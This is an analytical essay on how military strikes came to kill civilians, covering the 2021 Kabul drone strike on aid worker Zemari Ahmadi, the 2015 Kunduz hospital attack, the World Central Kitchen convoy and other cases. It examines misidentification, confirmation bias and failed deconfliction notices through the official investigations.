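On 29 August 2021, a US strike cell (a team that watches possible targets and directs attacks) followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for eight hours and still mistook its driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for a terrorist. The cell's drone fired a Hellfire missile that killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children.

At the time of the strike, US forces were in the last days of evacuating people from Kabul's airport. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans there. The most detailed official account of the strike is a briefing by General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command, transcribed in U.S. Central Command (2021). The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then investigated separately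 and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises his findings on one page, and the full report is classified.

### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders received more than 60 reports of imminent attacks, most from intercepted signals. Some conflicted with each other. A recurring detail was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla. Intelligence also pointed to a compound where the group's planners were thought to be working, and that morning the cell watched it with as many as six drones. Ahmadi's Corolla arrived there at 8:52.

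| Time | Seen from the air | What people learned later |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | Two men get out at the suspected compound, and a third hands them a bag | The third man was Ahmadi's boss |
| 9:05 | Another man with a bag gets in | |
| 9:35–11:22 | The men enter a second compound and later unload bags and jugs | It housed the aid organisation that employed Ahmadi |
| 12:11–1:27 | The men stop at an office building | |
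| 2:00–3:47 | Back at the second compound, men load the boot | The containers held water for Ahmadi's home |
| 4:11–4:39 | Three passengers get out, one at a time | |
| 4:51 | The car backs into a courtyard 3 km from the airport | Ahmadi lived there |
| 4:53 | The missile hits | |

The bag attracted attention because the airport bomber had used a computer bag. Said told reporters that the exchange of a similar one "wasn't lost on people", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At about the time the men were unloading the jugs, a report arrived that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon, the strike cell mistook the containers being loaded into the boot for explosives. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* explains that Ahmadi often filled large bottles at work because the water supply at his home was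 unreliable.

McKenzie said the cell fired when it did partly because the car had stopped, which was supposed to reduce the danger to passers-by. The car had stopped because the driver had arrived home. The cell also set the missile to explode inside the vehicle, which is a sensible precaution on a street but gave little protection to people in a walled family courtyard.

Official accounts differ on who decided to strike. McKenzie said the strike cell commander had the authority to fire. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* names General Chris Donahue, who commanded the ground forces at the airport, as the officer who approved the strike. One officer may have approved it and the other ordered it.

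### How little the car proved

The white Corolla is considered the most common vehicle on Afghan roads, according to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*. Any figure for Kabul is a guess, but if the city had 300,000 cars and one in ten was a white Corolla, the warning would have fitted 30,000 cars. A white Corolla chosen at random would then have had a 1 in 30,000 chance of being the right one, or 1 in 3,000 if the guess is ten times too high.

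The cell picked out Ahmadi's car because it had stopped at the suspected compound. The value of that clue depends on how likely the attackers' car was to stop there during the watch, and on how many harmless white Corollas would stop there on an ordinary day. If, for illustration, ten cars stop there each day and one in ten is a white Corolla, the cell should expect one harmless match a day. If the attackers' car had a 50 percent chance of stopping there, a white Corolla seen at the gate had about one chance in three of being theirs.

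| Cars calling at the compound in a day | Chance that the attackers' car would call | Probability that a white Corolla seen there was theirs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 10% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |

Even in the most favourable row, there is a 29 percent chance that the driver was harmless. Such a match is therefore a poor reason to destroy a car, though it justifies watching the car further.

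The lower rows apply if the cell was probably watching the wrong compound. McKenzie insisted that the compound was "very definitely associated with ISIS-K" and said rockets were fired at the airport from there within 24 hours. Later in the same briefing he said the launch was near the compound, which is weaker evidence about one particular house. Just Security cites New York Times reporting that the military still did not know where the ISIS-K building was. The Times' version fits better with Ahmadi's reason for being there, which was to collect a bag from his boss at an aid organisation.

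Said told reporters that he had no reason to question the intelligence itself, but that the process probably broke down in its correlation with "that house, and that car". There may well have been a plot involving a white Corolla. The reports did not name Ahmadi or identify his car, so staff had to connect a general warning to one house, and then the house to whichever white Corolla turned up. This was the same kind of mistake as in Takhar, where analysts joined two men's records, except that in Kabul they joined a report to a car. McKenzie's statement that "the intelligence was wrong on this vehicle" blurs the difference between a false report and a report matched to the wrong car, which matters because collecting more reports of the same kind would not have fixed the error.

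The cell may have had better grounds for suspecting Ahmadi's car than outsiders can see. According to Stars and Stripes, Said's classified report lists other features that the car shared with the one in the warning, and Said considered it reasonable to treat Ahmadi's car as a "vehicle of interest". But US forces never found the car in the warning.

### Why each stop made the cell more confident

Said found that confirmation bias had shaped how the cell interpreted the day's events. He explained that the analysts could have read Ahmadi's movements either as benign or as further evidence that he was a bomber.

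An ambiguous act should raise suspicion only if a bomber is more likely to do it than an ordinary driver. People carry computer bags to work, and they fill containers with water in a city where the supply is unreliable. Suppose the cell began with a one-in-three chance that the car was the attackers', as in the second row of the table, and wrongly doubled the odds for each of six ambiguous observations. These could be the bag, the jugs, the report about supplies, the afternoon loading, the car's approach to the airport and the man who walked up to it in the courtyard. The cell would be about 97 percent sure. If an ordinary driver was as likely as a bomber to produce each observation, the correct figure would still be one in three.

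The report about supplies must have looked the strongest of these, because it came from a different source and arrived at the right time. But 60 reports in 36 hours averages about 13 in an eight-hour watch. Ahmadi made nine stops that day, carrying people and goods, so one of those reports could easily have matched something he was doing by chance.

The first mistake led the cell to misjudge other people. It assessed the man in the courtyard as a co-conspirator because he approached the car. Just Security identifies him as Ahmadi's cousin, a former contractor for the US military. Nothing else reported about him suggested a threat.

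The cell also had no other car's movements to compare with the Corolla's. McKenzie said it tracked other people but lacked the resources to follow any of them as closely. If it had followed a second white Corolla, chosen at random, it might have learned that ordinary drivers in Kabul also collect bags and load containers. Following a second car would have taken drones away from other threats, a serious drawback three days after the airport bombing.

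An easier check was to find out who used the second compound. The car spent more than three and a half hours there in two visits, nearly half of the surveillance. The compound housed the office of Nutrition and Education International, a US aid organisation, and the strike cell apparently did not know this. Knowing it would have given the cell an obvious explanation for the bags, jugs and passengers, as well as a name and an employer to call. It would not have proved that Ahmadi was harmless, because an attacker can work for a charity.

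McKenzie stressed that the strike was not rushed, although he also told reporters that the cell could not study the driver's normal routine. Said thought the cell had too little time for the careful analysis that might have exposed the error. According to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, analysts usually spend days or longer learning a target's routine, and in Kabul they also no longer had anyone on the ground outside the airport. More days would probably have helped, since Ahmadi would have gone home and back to the same office. But extra time does not always expose a wrong match, as the long surveillance before the Takhar strike showed.

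### The children in the courtyard

The cell reported two adult men at the scene, one in the car and one outside it. Said's team reviewed the video and found a child visible about two minutes before the launch, which is roughly when the car pulled in on McKenzie's timeline. Said told reporters that the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer had to be looking for one. According to Just Security, he also told The New York Times that the video showed two children and four adults with nine seconds to go.

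Said's explanation is plausible. Investigators who already know that children died, and who can replay the video, will notice things that people watching live miss. But if a viewer had to be looking, that is also a reason to assign someone to look. The others in the cell had good reason to keep their eyes on the car because they were watching a suspected bomber.

CIA analysts may have noticed the children in time. Just Security cites reports by CNN and The New York Times that the analysts had indications of children at the site but were not in the same place as the cell, and that the information did not reach the operators before the launch. Said did not confirm this in detail, but he found communication breakdowns between the cell and its support teams, who could add context only through a secure chat. A cell that is about to fire may miss a typed message among everything else on the screen.

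### What journalists found that the cell lacked

Pentagon officials first called the strike a success and cited a large second explosion as evidence of a bomb in the car. McKenzie's investigators later concluded that the fireball most probably came from a propane tank just behind the car, though they could not rule out a small amount of explosives. Civilian experts consulted by The New York Times and The Washington Post had reached a similar conclusion within a few days. They noticed that nearby trees still had leaves and surrounding structures were intact, which would be unlikely after a large bomb.

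Times reporters with years of experience in Kabul also used security-camera footage of Ahmadi's journeys to reconstruct his day almost minute by minute. From street level, the same stops looked like a working day. Azmat Khan, one of the reporters, saw the drone video after the paper obtained it. "He is doing his job," she said of the driver in an NPR interview carried by Yellowstone Public Radio (2022).

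The cell could not have interviewed his colleagues that afternoon, and it did not have access to the security footage. But the military should have had a record of the aid office, the only information the journalists relied on that it could have had before the strike.

In 2023, after a lawsuit, the Times published 66 partly redacted pages from Central Command's own investigation. According to Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*, the newspaper found that assumptions and biases had led to the mistake, including a wrong judgement about a package that men had loaded. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* reports that the military knew of civilian casualties by 2 a.m. the next day. JURIST also says the investigation was never completed, which is hard to reconcile with McKenzie's briefing, where he presented its results. JURIST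 may mean that the published pages were incomplete.

Common Dreams concluded that officials had lied, but the evidence for this is mixed. About six hours after the strike, Central Command announced that civilian casualties were possible, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged on 1 September that others might have died. But he also called it a "righteous strike" while Central Command was already investigating. Officials could have sincerely believed they had hit a bomber and still have understated what they knew about the other victims.

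### No violation of law

Said found no violation of law, including the law of war. He judged that the people involved had genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat, and that their belief was wrong but "not unreasonable" given what they knew. He attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. He recommended better sharing of information during a strike, a review of how staff check for civilians, and procedures against confirmation bias. Those procedures would include a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*.

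Adam Schiff, who chaired the House intelligence committee and had received other information about the strike, doubted that the public summary provided real accountability. Daphne Eviatar argued in Amnesty International USA's *U.S. Military Denies Misconduct Involved in Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) that saying mistakes were made was not enough, and that the military had not addressed long-standing problems with its procedures and analysis. Good Morning America reported that Pentagon spokesman John Kirby later said he expected no personal accountability, because the process had failed and nobody had been negligent.

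The legal finding depends on what the cell knew and what it could reasonably have known. An honest and reasonable mistake about the facts does not make an attack unlawful, but the duty to verify targets applied here as it did at Minab. The missile hit more than seven hours after the car first reached the aid office. A central question is therefore whether the cell could feasibly have identified the office in that time while following dozens of other threats. Outsiders cannot tell how Said answered it, because his full report is secret.

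Said limited his recommendations to urgent self-defence strikes in cities, and advised against drawing conclusions about the rest of the drone programme. The threat in Kabul was unusual, and the rules required only reasonable certainty, while those for many other strikes required near certainty. But a former official who has largely defended the people who fly these missions argues in Just Security that the methods were developed over many years and that their flaws would affect other strikes. This is the stronger argument, since confirmation bias and the failure to record an aid office could both occur without the withdrawal deadline. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, told The Intercept that investigators had made the same recommendations many times before.

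### Lost doubts over Uruzgan, 2010

In an earlier case, on 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, southern Afghanistan, killing up to 23 civilians and injuring 12. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports that a Special Forces commander had believed the vehicles carried insurgents coming to attack his troops. The passengers were villagers, including students, shopkeepers and people with medical appointments, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*.

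The commander depended on information relayed by people who were far apart. A Predator drone's crew in Nevada operated the camera, while video analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat. The drone's pilot radioed information to an air controller with the troops, who told the commander. Derek Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published on Geographical Imaginations, reconstructs what happened to one sighting, using the records of the military investigation led by Major General Timothy McHale.

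| Who | What they reported or believed |
|---|---|
| Screeners, in the chat at 5:38 a.m. | Two children beside one vehicle |
| Drone pilot, by radio the same minute | "Two possible children" |
| Ground commander, according to McHale | Only armed men of military age |

The crew had argued with the screeners. The camera operator doubted that children would be out so early, and the pilot complained that the screeners had not written "possible child". The pilot later told McHale that he said "possible" whenever the crew was unsure of a screener's identification. This was a reasonable habit, but it did not make clear who was unsure. If he had told the controller that the screeners had seen two children and the crew had not, the commander would have known that trained analysts disagreed with the crew, and could have asked for another look.

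Claims about weapons became firmer as they were passed along. At 5:31 the controller was still stressing the need for positive identification. Three minutes later the screeners reported a possible weapon on one man. At 5:36 staff at the Special Forces operations centre logged positive identification of 43 to 55 people carrying weapons. They made no further entries for two hours. The officer on duty had been in the post for three weeks, and his more senior colleagues were asleep.

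The crew's interpretation also followed the pattern seen in Kabul. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the camera operator took this as a sign they were Taliban, although many Afghan civilians pray at that hour. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) adds that intercepted messages had described insurgents gathering to attack. As with the warning about the white Corolla, the messages may have been accurate but not about these vehicles. McHale praised the commander's tactical patience in waiting several hours before the attack, but during that time the commander mostly received more reports from a crew that had already decided who the passengers were.

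According to Type Investigations (2013), Air Force General Robert Otto, who led a separate inquiry, wrote that the crew's faulty communications had allowed adolescents to be "transformed into military aged males". General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two others. He also ordered training changes, including standard terms for use under stress. Eleven years later, the support teams watching Ahmadi's car could still send observations to the strike cell only by chat.

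## Protected sites that had been notified: Kunduz, Gaza and Syria

The strike cell in Kabul apparently did not know that it was watching an aid organisation's office. Six years earlier, on 3 October 2015, a US gunship destroyed a hospital in the northern Afghan city of Kunduz, although the hospital had been on the US military's no-strike list for almost a year and its operators had sent the coordinates again four days before the attack. At least 35 people in the military received the location, but the gunship's crew did not.

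### How a notification reaches a crew

An aid organisation needs to send a clinic's coordinates for deconfliction only once, unless the clinic moves. It has to send a new notification for every convoy trip, giving the route, vehicles and timing, and that information is useless a few hours later.

The law protects a hospital whether or not anyone has sent its coordinates. Notification only helps soldiers obey the law, and it works only if the information is passed on intact through several handovers.

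| Handover | How the message can stop |
|---|---|
| The aid organisation sends a location or route to a coordinating office | The coordinates are wrong or out of date |
| The office forwards it to the military headquarters | It stays in an inbox or goes to the wrong command |
| Headquarters staff enter it on the no-strike list | They enter it too late, or under a name that others don't recognise |
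| Planners and the operations centre compare targets with the list | Nobody opens the list, or they check a different building from the one the crew is aiming at |
| The operations centre passes it to the crew | The aircraft has already left, or its data link is down |
| During an attack, a call from the site travels back to the crew | The caller doesn't know whose aircraft it is, and each office checks before passing the call on |

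### The gunship over Kunduz, October 2015

The Kunduz hospital was a trauma centre run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), which treated the wounded from every side. The Taliban captured Kunduz in late September 2015, and US Special Forces went in with Afghan units to help retake it. The fullest account of the attack is U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), by Major General William Hickman.

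On 29 September 2015 MSF sent the NATO headquarters in Kabul the latitude and longitude of its four sites in the Kunduz area. A UN official emailed the same information that day, and headquarters staff began distributing it on 30 September. The trauma centre had been in the US no-strike database since October 2014, under the name "Kondoz Hospital". Staff added MSF's other three sites only on 23 October 2015, almost three weeks after the attack.

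The plan for retaking the city went through two headquarters and their lawyers, none of whom consulted the no-strike list. Checking the list at that stage might not have prevented the attack. The ground force's intended target that night was an Afghan intelligence service compound, about 400 metres from the hospital, that the Taliban had reportedly taken over. Because the compound was not a hospital, comparing it with the list would have raised no alarm unless someone had also noticed the protected site nearby.

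The aircraft was an AC-130, which circles a target and fires cannon from its side. It took off 69 minutes early on 2 October because the aircraft supporting the ground troops had used up its ammunition. The crew left without a full briefing or any map of protected sites. At 6:47 p.m. an officer at the air operations headquarters emailed them material that included the hospital's location, but the aircraft's data link failed before the message arrived. Investigators examined the crew's computer and found that it had received the email on the afternoon of 4 October. Headquarters had not asked whether the crew received it or tried to send the location by radio.

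According to The Intercept (2016), the crew over Kunduz moved into a wider orbit to avoid what General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, later described as a surface-to-air missile. The aircraft's sensors were less accurate from there. An air controller with the ground force radioed the correct coordinates of the intelligence compound, but the aircraft's camera pointed to an open field some 330 metres west of it. The crew looked for a building that could be the target and found a large compound about 300 metres from the field. This compound was the hospital. The navigator asked whether it was the target, and 15 seconds later the controller said it was.

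Neither the controller nor the ground commander could see either building, and they didn't tell the crew this. The commander relied on descriptions from Afghan forces, passed on through an interpreter. When the navigator reported nine people walking around the compound, the controller replied that the Taliban held the compound and that the nine were therefore hostile.

The crew had its best chance to find the mistake when the aircraft returned to a position above the city and the camera operator entered the coordinates again. This time they pointed to a different building, the real target, which he thought looked like a prison. He asked to be "100% sure" of the compound before the crew called anyone hostile. The navigator asked the controller for a better description, but told him that the coordinates led to an open field and did not mention that they now led to a second compound.

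The controller described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. Hickman's team observed that this would match much of urban Afghanistan, so it did little to distinguish two walled compounds. The gate seemed more distinctive. The hospital had a covered entrance on its north side, while the crew could see a vehicle gate only on the south side of the intelligence compound. The crew decided that the hospital was the better match and stopped relying on the coordinates. Later the navigator asked the controller to confirm that the target was the T-shaped building, and the controller agreed. A leading question like this reveals the answer the crew expects, so an open question about the building's shape would have been a better test.

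The commander said he authorised the attack because he believed an Afghan convoy on its way to the target was under fire. The convoy was still about nine kilometres from the target, and the gunship's crew could see it. Hickman found this account implausible and concluded that the commander had wanted to weaken the target before the Afghans arrived, which the rules of engagement did not allow. Some of the crew were uneasy about his vague instructions, but they asked how to attack and under which rules, and no longer questioned the target's location.

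At 2:07 a.m. an officer on the aircraft radioed the air operations headquarters with the coordinates of the building the crew was about to hit. The headquarters had received the hospital's coordinates on 30 September, but nobody there read the message back or compared the two sets of coordinates. The crew, which had been watching the hospital for most of the previous 68 minutes, opened fire at 2:08.

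### Thirty minutes of firing

MSF began calling at 2:19, when its country representative phoned an officer of the special operations task force at Bagram, the main US air base, to say that an airstrike was hitting the hospital. The task force could not see what the gunship's crew was seeing. It thought the Afghan operation was aimed at the city's prison and had a drone watching the prison instead.

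The crew gave the task force's operations centre the target's coordinates when asked. The centre's controller then asked whether there had been any effects on "the Kunduz Trauma Center to the south", and the crew answered that all its fire was landing in and around the T-shaped building. Neither man realised they were talking about the same place. The coordinates matched the hospital on the task force's own display, but the officer who had taken the first call did not tell the room that the gunship was hitting the trauma centre until 2:33, after phoning MSF again to confirm the hospital's position. The firing ended at about 2:38.

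The operations centre never ordered the crew to stop while it checked. The one reason to hesitate was that a pause could endanger troops who needed the gunship's protection. But comparing two sets of coordinates takes about a minute, and the aircraft was circling overhead and could have resumed firing. The hospital's call was a more specific reason to pause than anything staff had heard about troops in danger at that building.

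MSF maintains that the attack lasted more than an hour, according to the public broadcaster KPBS (2016). The aircraft's recordings show just over 30 minutes of firing, and they are the better evidence for how long the gunfire lasted. The fire in the main building burned for hours.

### The dead and the war-crime dispute

Hickman's team counted at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF (2016) later put the dead at 42, including 14 of its staff. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* repeats the higher figure but notes that nobody has independently verified it. MSF's count is probably closer to the truth, because MSF knew its staff and many of the patients and had more time to identify bodies.

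The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as removal from command, reprimands and retraining, but brought no criminal charges. Central Command accepted that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict. It did not call this a war crime, saying the term is usually reserved for intentional attacks on civilians or protected places.

There is strong evidence that nobody on the aircraft or in the ground force knew the building was a hospital. But intent is not the only possible test, because the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of General Stanislav Galić that a reckless attack on civilians can be wilful. The UN mission in Afghanistan wrote in late 2015 that the Kunduz attack might amount to a war crime, while acknowledging that it did not know whether the attack was deliberate. Under the recklessness standard, much depends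 on whether the crew's second look at the coordinates made the danger obvious. The operator who asked for certainty evidently thought something was wrong, though the crew came to sincerely believe it had the right building.

MSF wanted an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body that needs the consent of the governments concerned. The United States and Afghanistan did not consent. Such an inquiry could have examined several of Hickman's general findings that the US commander in Afghanistan, General John Campbell, rejected as unrelated to the immediate cause of the strike. Little of their content is public. The inquiry could also have tried to establish which Afghan had described the target to the ground commander, which investigators had been unable to do.

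Half of the Kunduz hospital's 130 patients on 30 September were Taliban fighters, and US intelligence had reports of senior Taliban visiting. Wounded fighters do not make a hospital a legitimate target, and Hickman found no specific intelligence confirming that the Taliban used it as a command post or weapons store. Still, someone on the Afghan side might have wanted it hit, and the description of a north gate fitted the hospital better than the intelligence compound. The strongest evidence against deliberate deception is that the Afghans had supplied the right coordinates for the compound, which someone trying to steer the gunship to the hospital would probably not have done.

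### The Red Cross warehouses in Kabul, 2001

MSF had put two of its own flags on the hospital's roof. Hickman thought that a red cross, a red crescent or a red "H" might have prevented the attack. But on 16 October 2001, US aircraft bombed warehouses of the International Committee of the Red Cross in Kabul that were marked with large red crosses. The organisation told US authorities again where its buildings were. On 26 October, US aircraft bombed the same compound and destroyed food and blankets meant for tens of thousands of people.

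The Pentagon attributed the second attack to human error in the targeting process. A roof marking can prevent an attack only if someone sees it, recognises it and is free to call off the attack. When planners have chosen a building in advance and given the crew its coordinates, the warning has to reach the planners. They should have been easy to identify after the first bombing, because they had just sent aircraft to the same site. The repeat attack suggests that the people handling the complaint were not the people managing the target list.

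### World Central Kitchen, April 2024

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones fired on three vehicles belonging to World Central Kitchen, a food charity, in central Gaza. The strikes killed the Australian aid worker Zomi Frankcom, three of her colleagues and three British security staff. The charity had arranged the trip through COGAT, the Israeli defence ministry office that coordinates international civilian activity in Gaza. According to KVNU, the Israeli military accepted that the charity had coordinated its movements correctly and that a comprehensive plan was in place.

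The Israeli military released its findings within four days. According to IDF (2024), soldiers saw a gunman on one of the aid trucks that the charity was moving to a warehouse. Ynet's *IDF admits to fatal missteps in misidentification of aid workers in Gaza* adds that pickups had joined the convoy without the fire control centre noticing, and that attempts to contact the charity failed. When three cars left the warehouse, soldiers thought someone getting into one of them had a rifle. The investigators told reporters that in hindsight it appeared to be a bag. Michigan Public reported that it was after 10 p.m. and the drones' cameras could not make out the charity's logos on the cars' roofs.

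The army had received the notification but did not pass it to the people who needed it. The Jerusalem Post's *Herzi Halevi to reprimand commander of IDF Southern Command over WCK killings* (2024) cites the military's chief spokesman, who blamed internal failures that kept critical information from going down the chain of command. The officers who approved the strikes were convinced that the cars carried Hamas operatives, so they interpreted a bag and an unmarked roof in the dark as they would have for any suspect vehicle. The charity's plan should have led them to expect aid workers' cars.

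The missing plan was one of several failures. Ynet reports that the strikes were unauthorised and that Israeli troops faced no immediate risk. The drones fired three times, hitting survivors of the first strike after they moved to another of the cars. The officers could have used each pause to ask who had left the warehouse, but they appear to have treated the survivors as fleeing fighters.

The military dismissed two officers and reprimanded three others, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel dismisses two officers over deadly drone strikes on aid workers* (2024). World Central Kitchen replied that the army could not credibly investigate its own failure, and called for an independent commission. Australia then appointed Mark Binskin, a former head of its armed forces, to examine Israel's response. He visited Israel and spoke to the charity and its security contractor. ABC News'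 *Australian inquiry blames Israeli military failings for fatal drone attack* reports that he, too, blamed mistaken identification, poor decisions and serious failures to follow procedures. His agreement makes the military's account more credible, though much of his information about the officers' decisions had to come from the military.

Binskin also thought that the soldiers had probably mistaken armed guards for Hamas fighters. His report, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT, 2024), says the charity's security staff were unarmed so that Israeli forces would not misidentify them. Some guards may have ignored the rule, or the gunmen may not have been part of the charity's security arrangements. Either way, the plan the charity sent to COGAT would not have prepared a drone crew to see a man with a gun. Notifying the military of a route is more useful if the notification also covers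 the guards, and if the crew has someone to call when what it sees doesn't match the plan.

### Ambulances and a hospital in Gaza, 2025

On 23 March 2025, Israeli troops in Rafah, in southern Gaza, shot at ambulances and other emergency vehicles and killed 15 people, most of them paramedics and rescue workers. The military first claimed that the vehicles had approached suspiciously without lights, but a video from a dead paramedic's phone showed their headlights and emergency lights on. An army inquiry in April found professional failures and breaches of orders. It attributed a deputy battalion commander's first decision to fire partly to poor visibility at night. The military dismissed him and also faulted him for an inaccurate report. The Palestine Red Crescent rejected the findings.

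The Rafah case shows a danger of relying on notifications. If soldiers come to see coordination as what makes a vehicle safe, they may treat an unannounced ambulance as suspect. Emergency crews often can't give advance notice because they leave when someone calls for help.

In August 2025, Israeli forces struck Nasser hospital in Khan Younis twice within minutes and killed at least 20 people, including five journalists. The army knew the building was a hospital. According to its initial inquiry, troops were aiming at a camera that they believed Hamas was using to watch them. Reuters had been broadcasting live from that spot, and its cameraman was among the dead. If the army's account is right, the error was about whose camera it was, which a no-strike list would not have corrected.

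### The wrong location given to Russia, 2016

Armed forces can also give others a chance to object by telling them where they are about to strike. On 17 September 2016, the US-led coalition did this before bombing forces allied with the Syrian government near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, mistaking them for Islamic State fighters. According to Babb (2016), in *US-led Coalition Blames Human Error in Strike on Syria-aligned Forces*, the US counted at least 15 dead, without access to the site, and Russia counted 62.

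The mistake began when analysts wrongly labelled a vehicle as belonging to the Islamic State. When people at a camp received it "with deference", the analysts concluded that the whole camp belonged to the group too, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces*. The men wore no visible uniforms or insignia. The Hill's *US military blames September strike against Syrian forces on human error* reports that one analyst doubted they were Islamic State fighters, but few others saw his view.

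The coalition had a hotline with Russia, which had forces supporting the Syrian government. Air Force Times (2016) reports that on this occasion the coalition called in advance to warn the Russians of a strike for the first time, but the officer gave the wrong location. Press accounts put the error at three or nine kilometres, probably because they measured different things. World Beyond War's *US strikes on Syrian troops* says the caller placed the targets nine kilometres south of the local airfield, when they were three and six kilometres from it. If these points lie roughly in a line, the location was off by three to six kilometres, and nine was its distance from the airfield.

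Once the bombing started, Russian officers called the hotline. They wanted to speak to their usual contact, who was unavailable, and 27 minutes passed before their message got through. About half of the strikes took place in that time, according to DW's *Errors behind US-led coalition strikes on Syrian forces*. The coalition then stopped the attack. Whoever answered the phone needed the authority to halt it, or at least an instruction to ask why the officers were calling.

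Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, insisted that the attack was no accident, citing the fact that several aircraft had kept bombing for close to an hour, according to *Human Error Blamed in Deadly US Strike on Syrian Troops* (2016). The duration is weak evidence, since pilots who believe they are hitting the right people have no reason to stop early. The wrong location that the coalition gave the Russians is more awkward for the coalition, because it kept them from objecting. Brigadier General Richard Coe, who led the investigation, acknowledged that the right location might have allowed the Russians to prevent the attack. But a coalition that wanted to hit Syrian troops could have chosen not to call the Russians, as it had not called before other strikes.

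### Hospitals on the UN's list in Syria

In the cases from Kunduz to Deir ez-Zor, the attackers' own investigators concluded that a warning had not reached the right people or that soldiers had misjudged what they saw. In north-west Syria, the suspicion is that the attackers did receive the warnings. The UN gave the warring parties, including Russia, the locations of hospitals and other sites so that they would not be attacked, but attacks on those sites continued. Secretary-General António Guterres set up a board of inquiry in August 2019 and released a summary of its 185-page report in April 2020.

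The board examined attacks on seven sites. It concluded that "the Government of Syria and/or its allies" had highly probably carried out most of them, according to Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* (2020). The Garden Island reports that the board found it only plausible that they had attacked one health centre, and thought an armed opposition group had probably attacked a Palestinian refugee camp. The Syrian government did not answer the board's repeated requests to visit. Guterres concluded that the parties had failed in their legal duty to spare civilian sites on the list, according to UN News (2020).

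Critics objected that the board had not named Russia. Six months earlier, The New York Times had matched Russian pilots' radio messages to attacks on four hospitals over 12 hours in May 2019. Russia denied targeting hospitals. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, which documents abuses in the war, also complained that the board had overlooked the UN's own failures.

Attackers who have a list of hospitals may ignore it or use it to find the hospitals. It is hard to prove which they did, because they can also locate a hospital with a drone or an informant. One test would be to compare how often listed hospitals and similar unlisted ones were hit. Similar rates would suggest that attackers ignored the list, and a higher rate for listed hospitals would suggest that they used it to choose targets. The comparison could still mislead, because hospitals in the most heavily bombed towns had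 the most reason to register. The board looked at only seven incidents, too few for such a comparison.

By January 2021 the UN had an advisory panel on how deconfliction in Syria should work (United Nations, *Independent Senior Advisory Panel on Humanitarian Deconfliction in the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2021). The panel could help with errors in the list of notified sites or delays in sharing it, but it could not make a party honour the list. Unlike MSF in Kunduz, a hospital director in Idlib therefore had to choose between withholding his coordinates, risking a mistaken strike, and sending them, risking that a pilot would use them to target the hospital.

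## Human target review: how often errors occur and what reforms changed

The strikes described so far became known because they went badly wrong, so they don't show how common such errors are. Larry Lewis and his colleagues at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, have analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. The Pentagon's own reviews of strikes in Iraq and Syria, which The New York Times obtained through information requests and lawsuits, mention misidentification in only 4 percent of cases.

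### Half of the casualties, or 4 percent of the cases

CNA counts a case as misidentification when forces attack civilians they mistake for a military target. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) divides these cases into misperception, in which soldiers misread how people look or behave, and misassociation, in which they attach information about a real target to the wrong people. If forces attack a real target and also hit civilians nearby, CNA classifies the harm as collateral damage.

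The estimate of about half comes from CNA (2018), which gives several examples. In May 2011 US soldiers in Kunar province, eastern Afghanistan, saw people digging and moving rocks on a ridge. The soldiers had been attacked every day for a week. They thought the people were men because nobody wore a headscarf, and they thought one had a weapon on his back. Their attack killed one girl and wounded four others, aged between 6 and 17. The children had been cutting grass with sickles and using their headscarves to carry it.

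The military had assumed that its forces were hitting valid targets and that civilians died because they were nearby. Lewis and Ilachinski blame faulty assumptions such as this for the failure of its efforts to reduce civilian casualties between 2006 and 2008. More accurate bombs do not protect civilians whom a crew has mistaken for the enemy.

But the estimate of about half doesn't measure errors in target records. In *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis paper for the Joint Staff, Lewis found that misidentification often happened in self-defence, when troops judged on the spot that someone was about to attack. No database could have identified the girls in Kunar. Lewis also noted that reliable counts of civilian casualties in Afghanistan began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war.

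Some information errors also fall outside CNA's category. In June 2015 a coalition strike hit a car-bomb factory in Hawija, northern Iraq, setting off the explosives inside. Planners had listed a shed as the nearest civilian concern, but displaced families had recently moved into empty houses in the area. A military investigation found that as many as 70 civilians may have died, according to Khan (2021). A count of misidentifications would leave this strike out because the factory was a real target, even though the planners had wrong information about the district.

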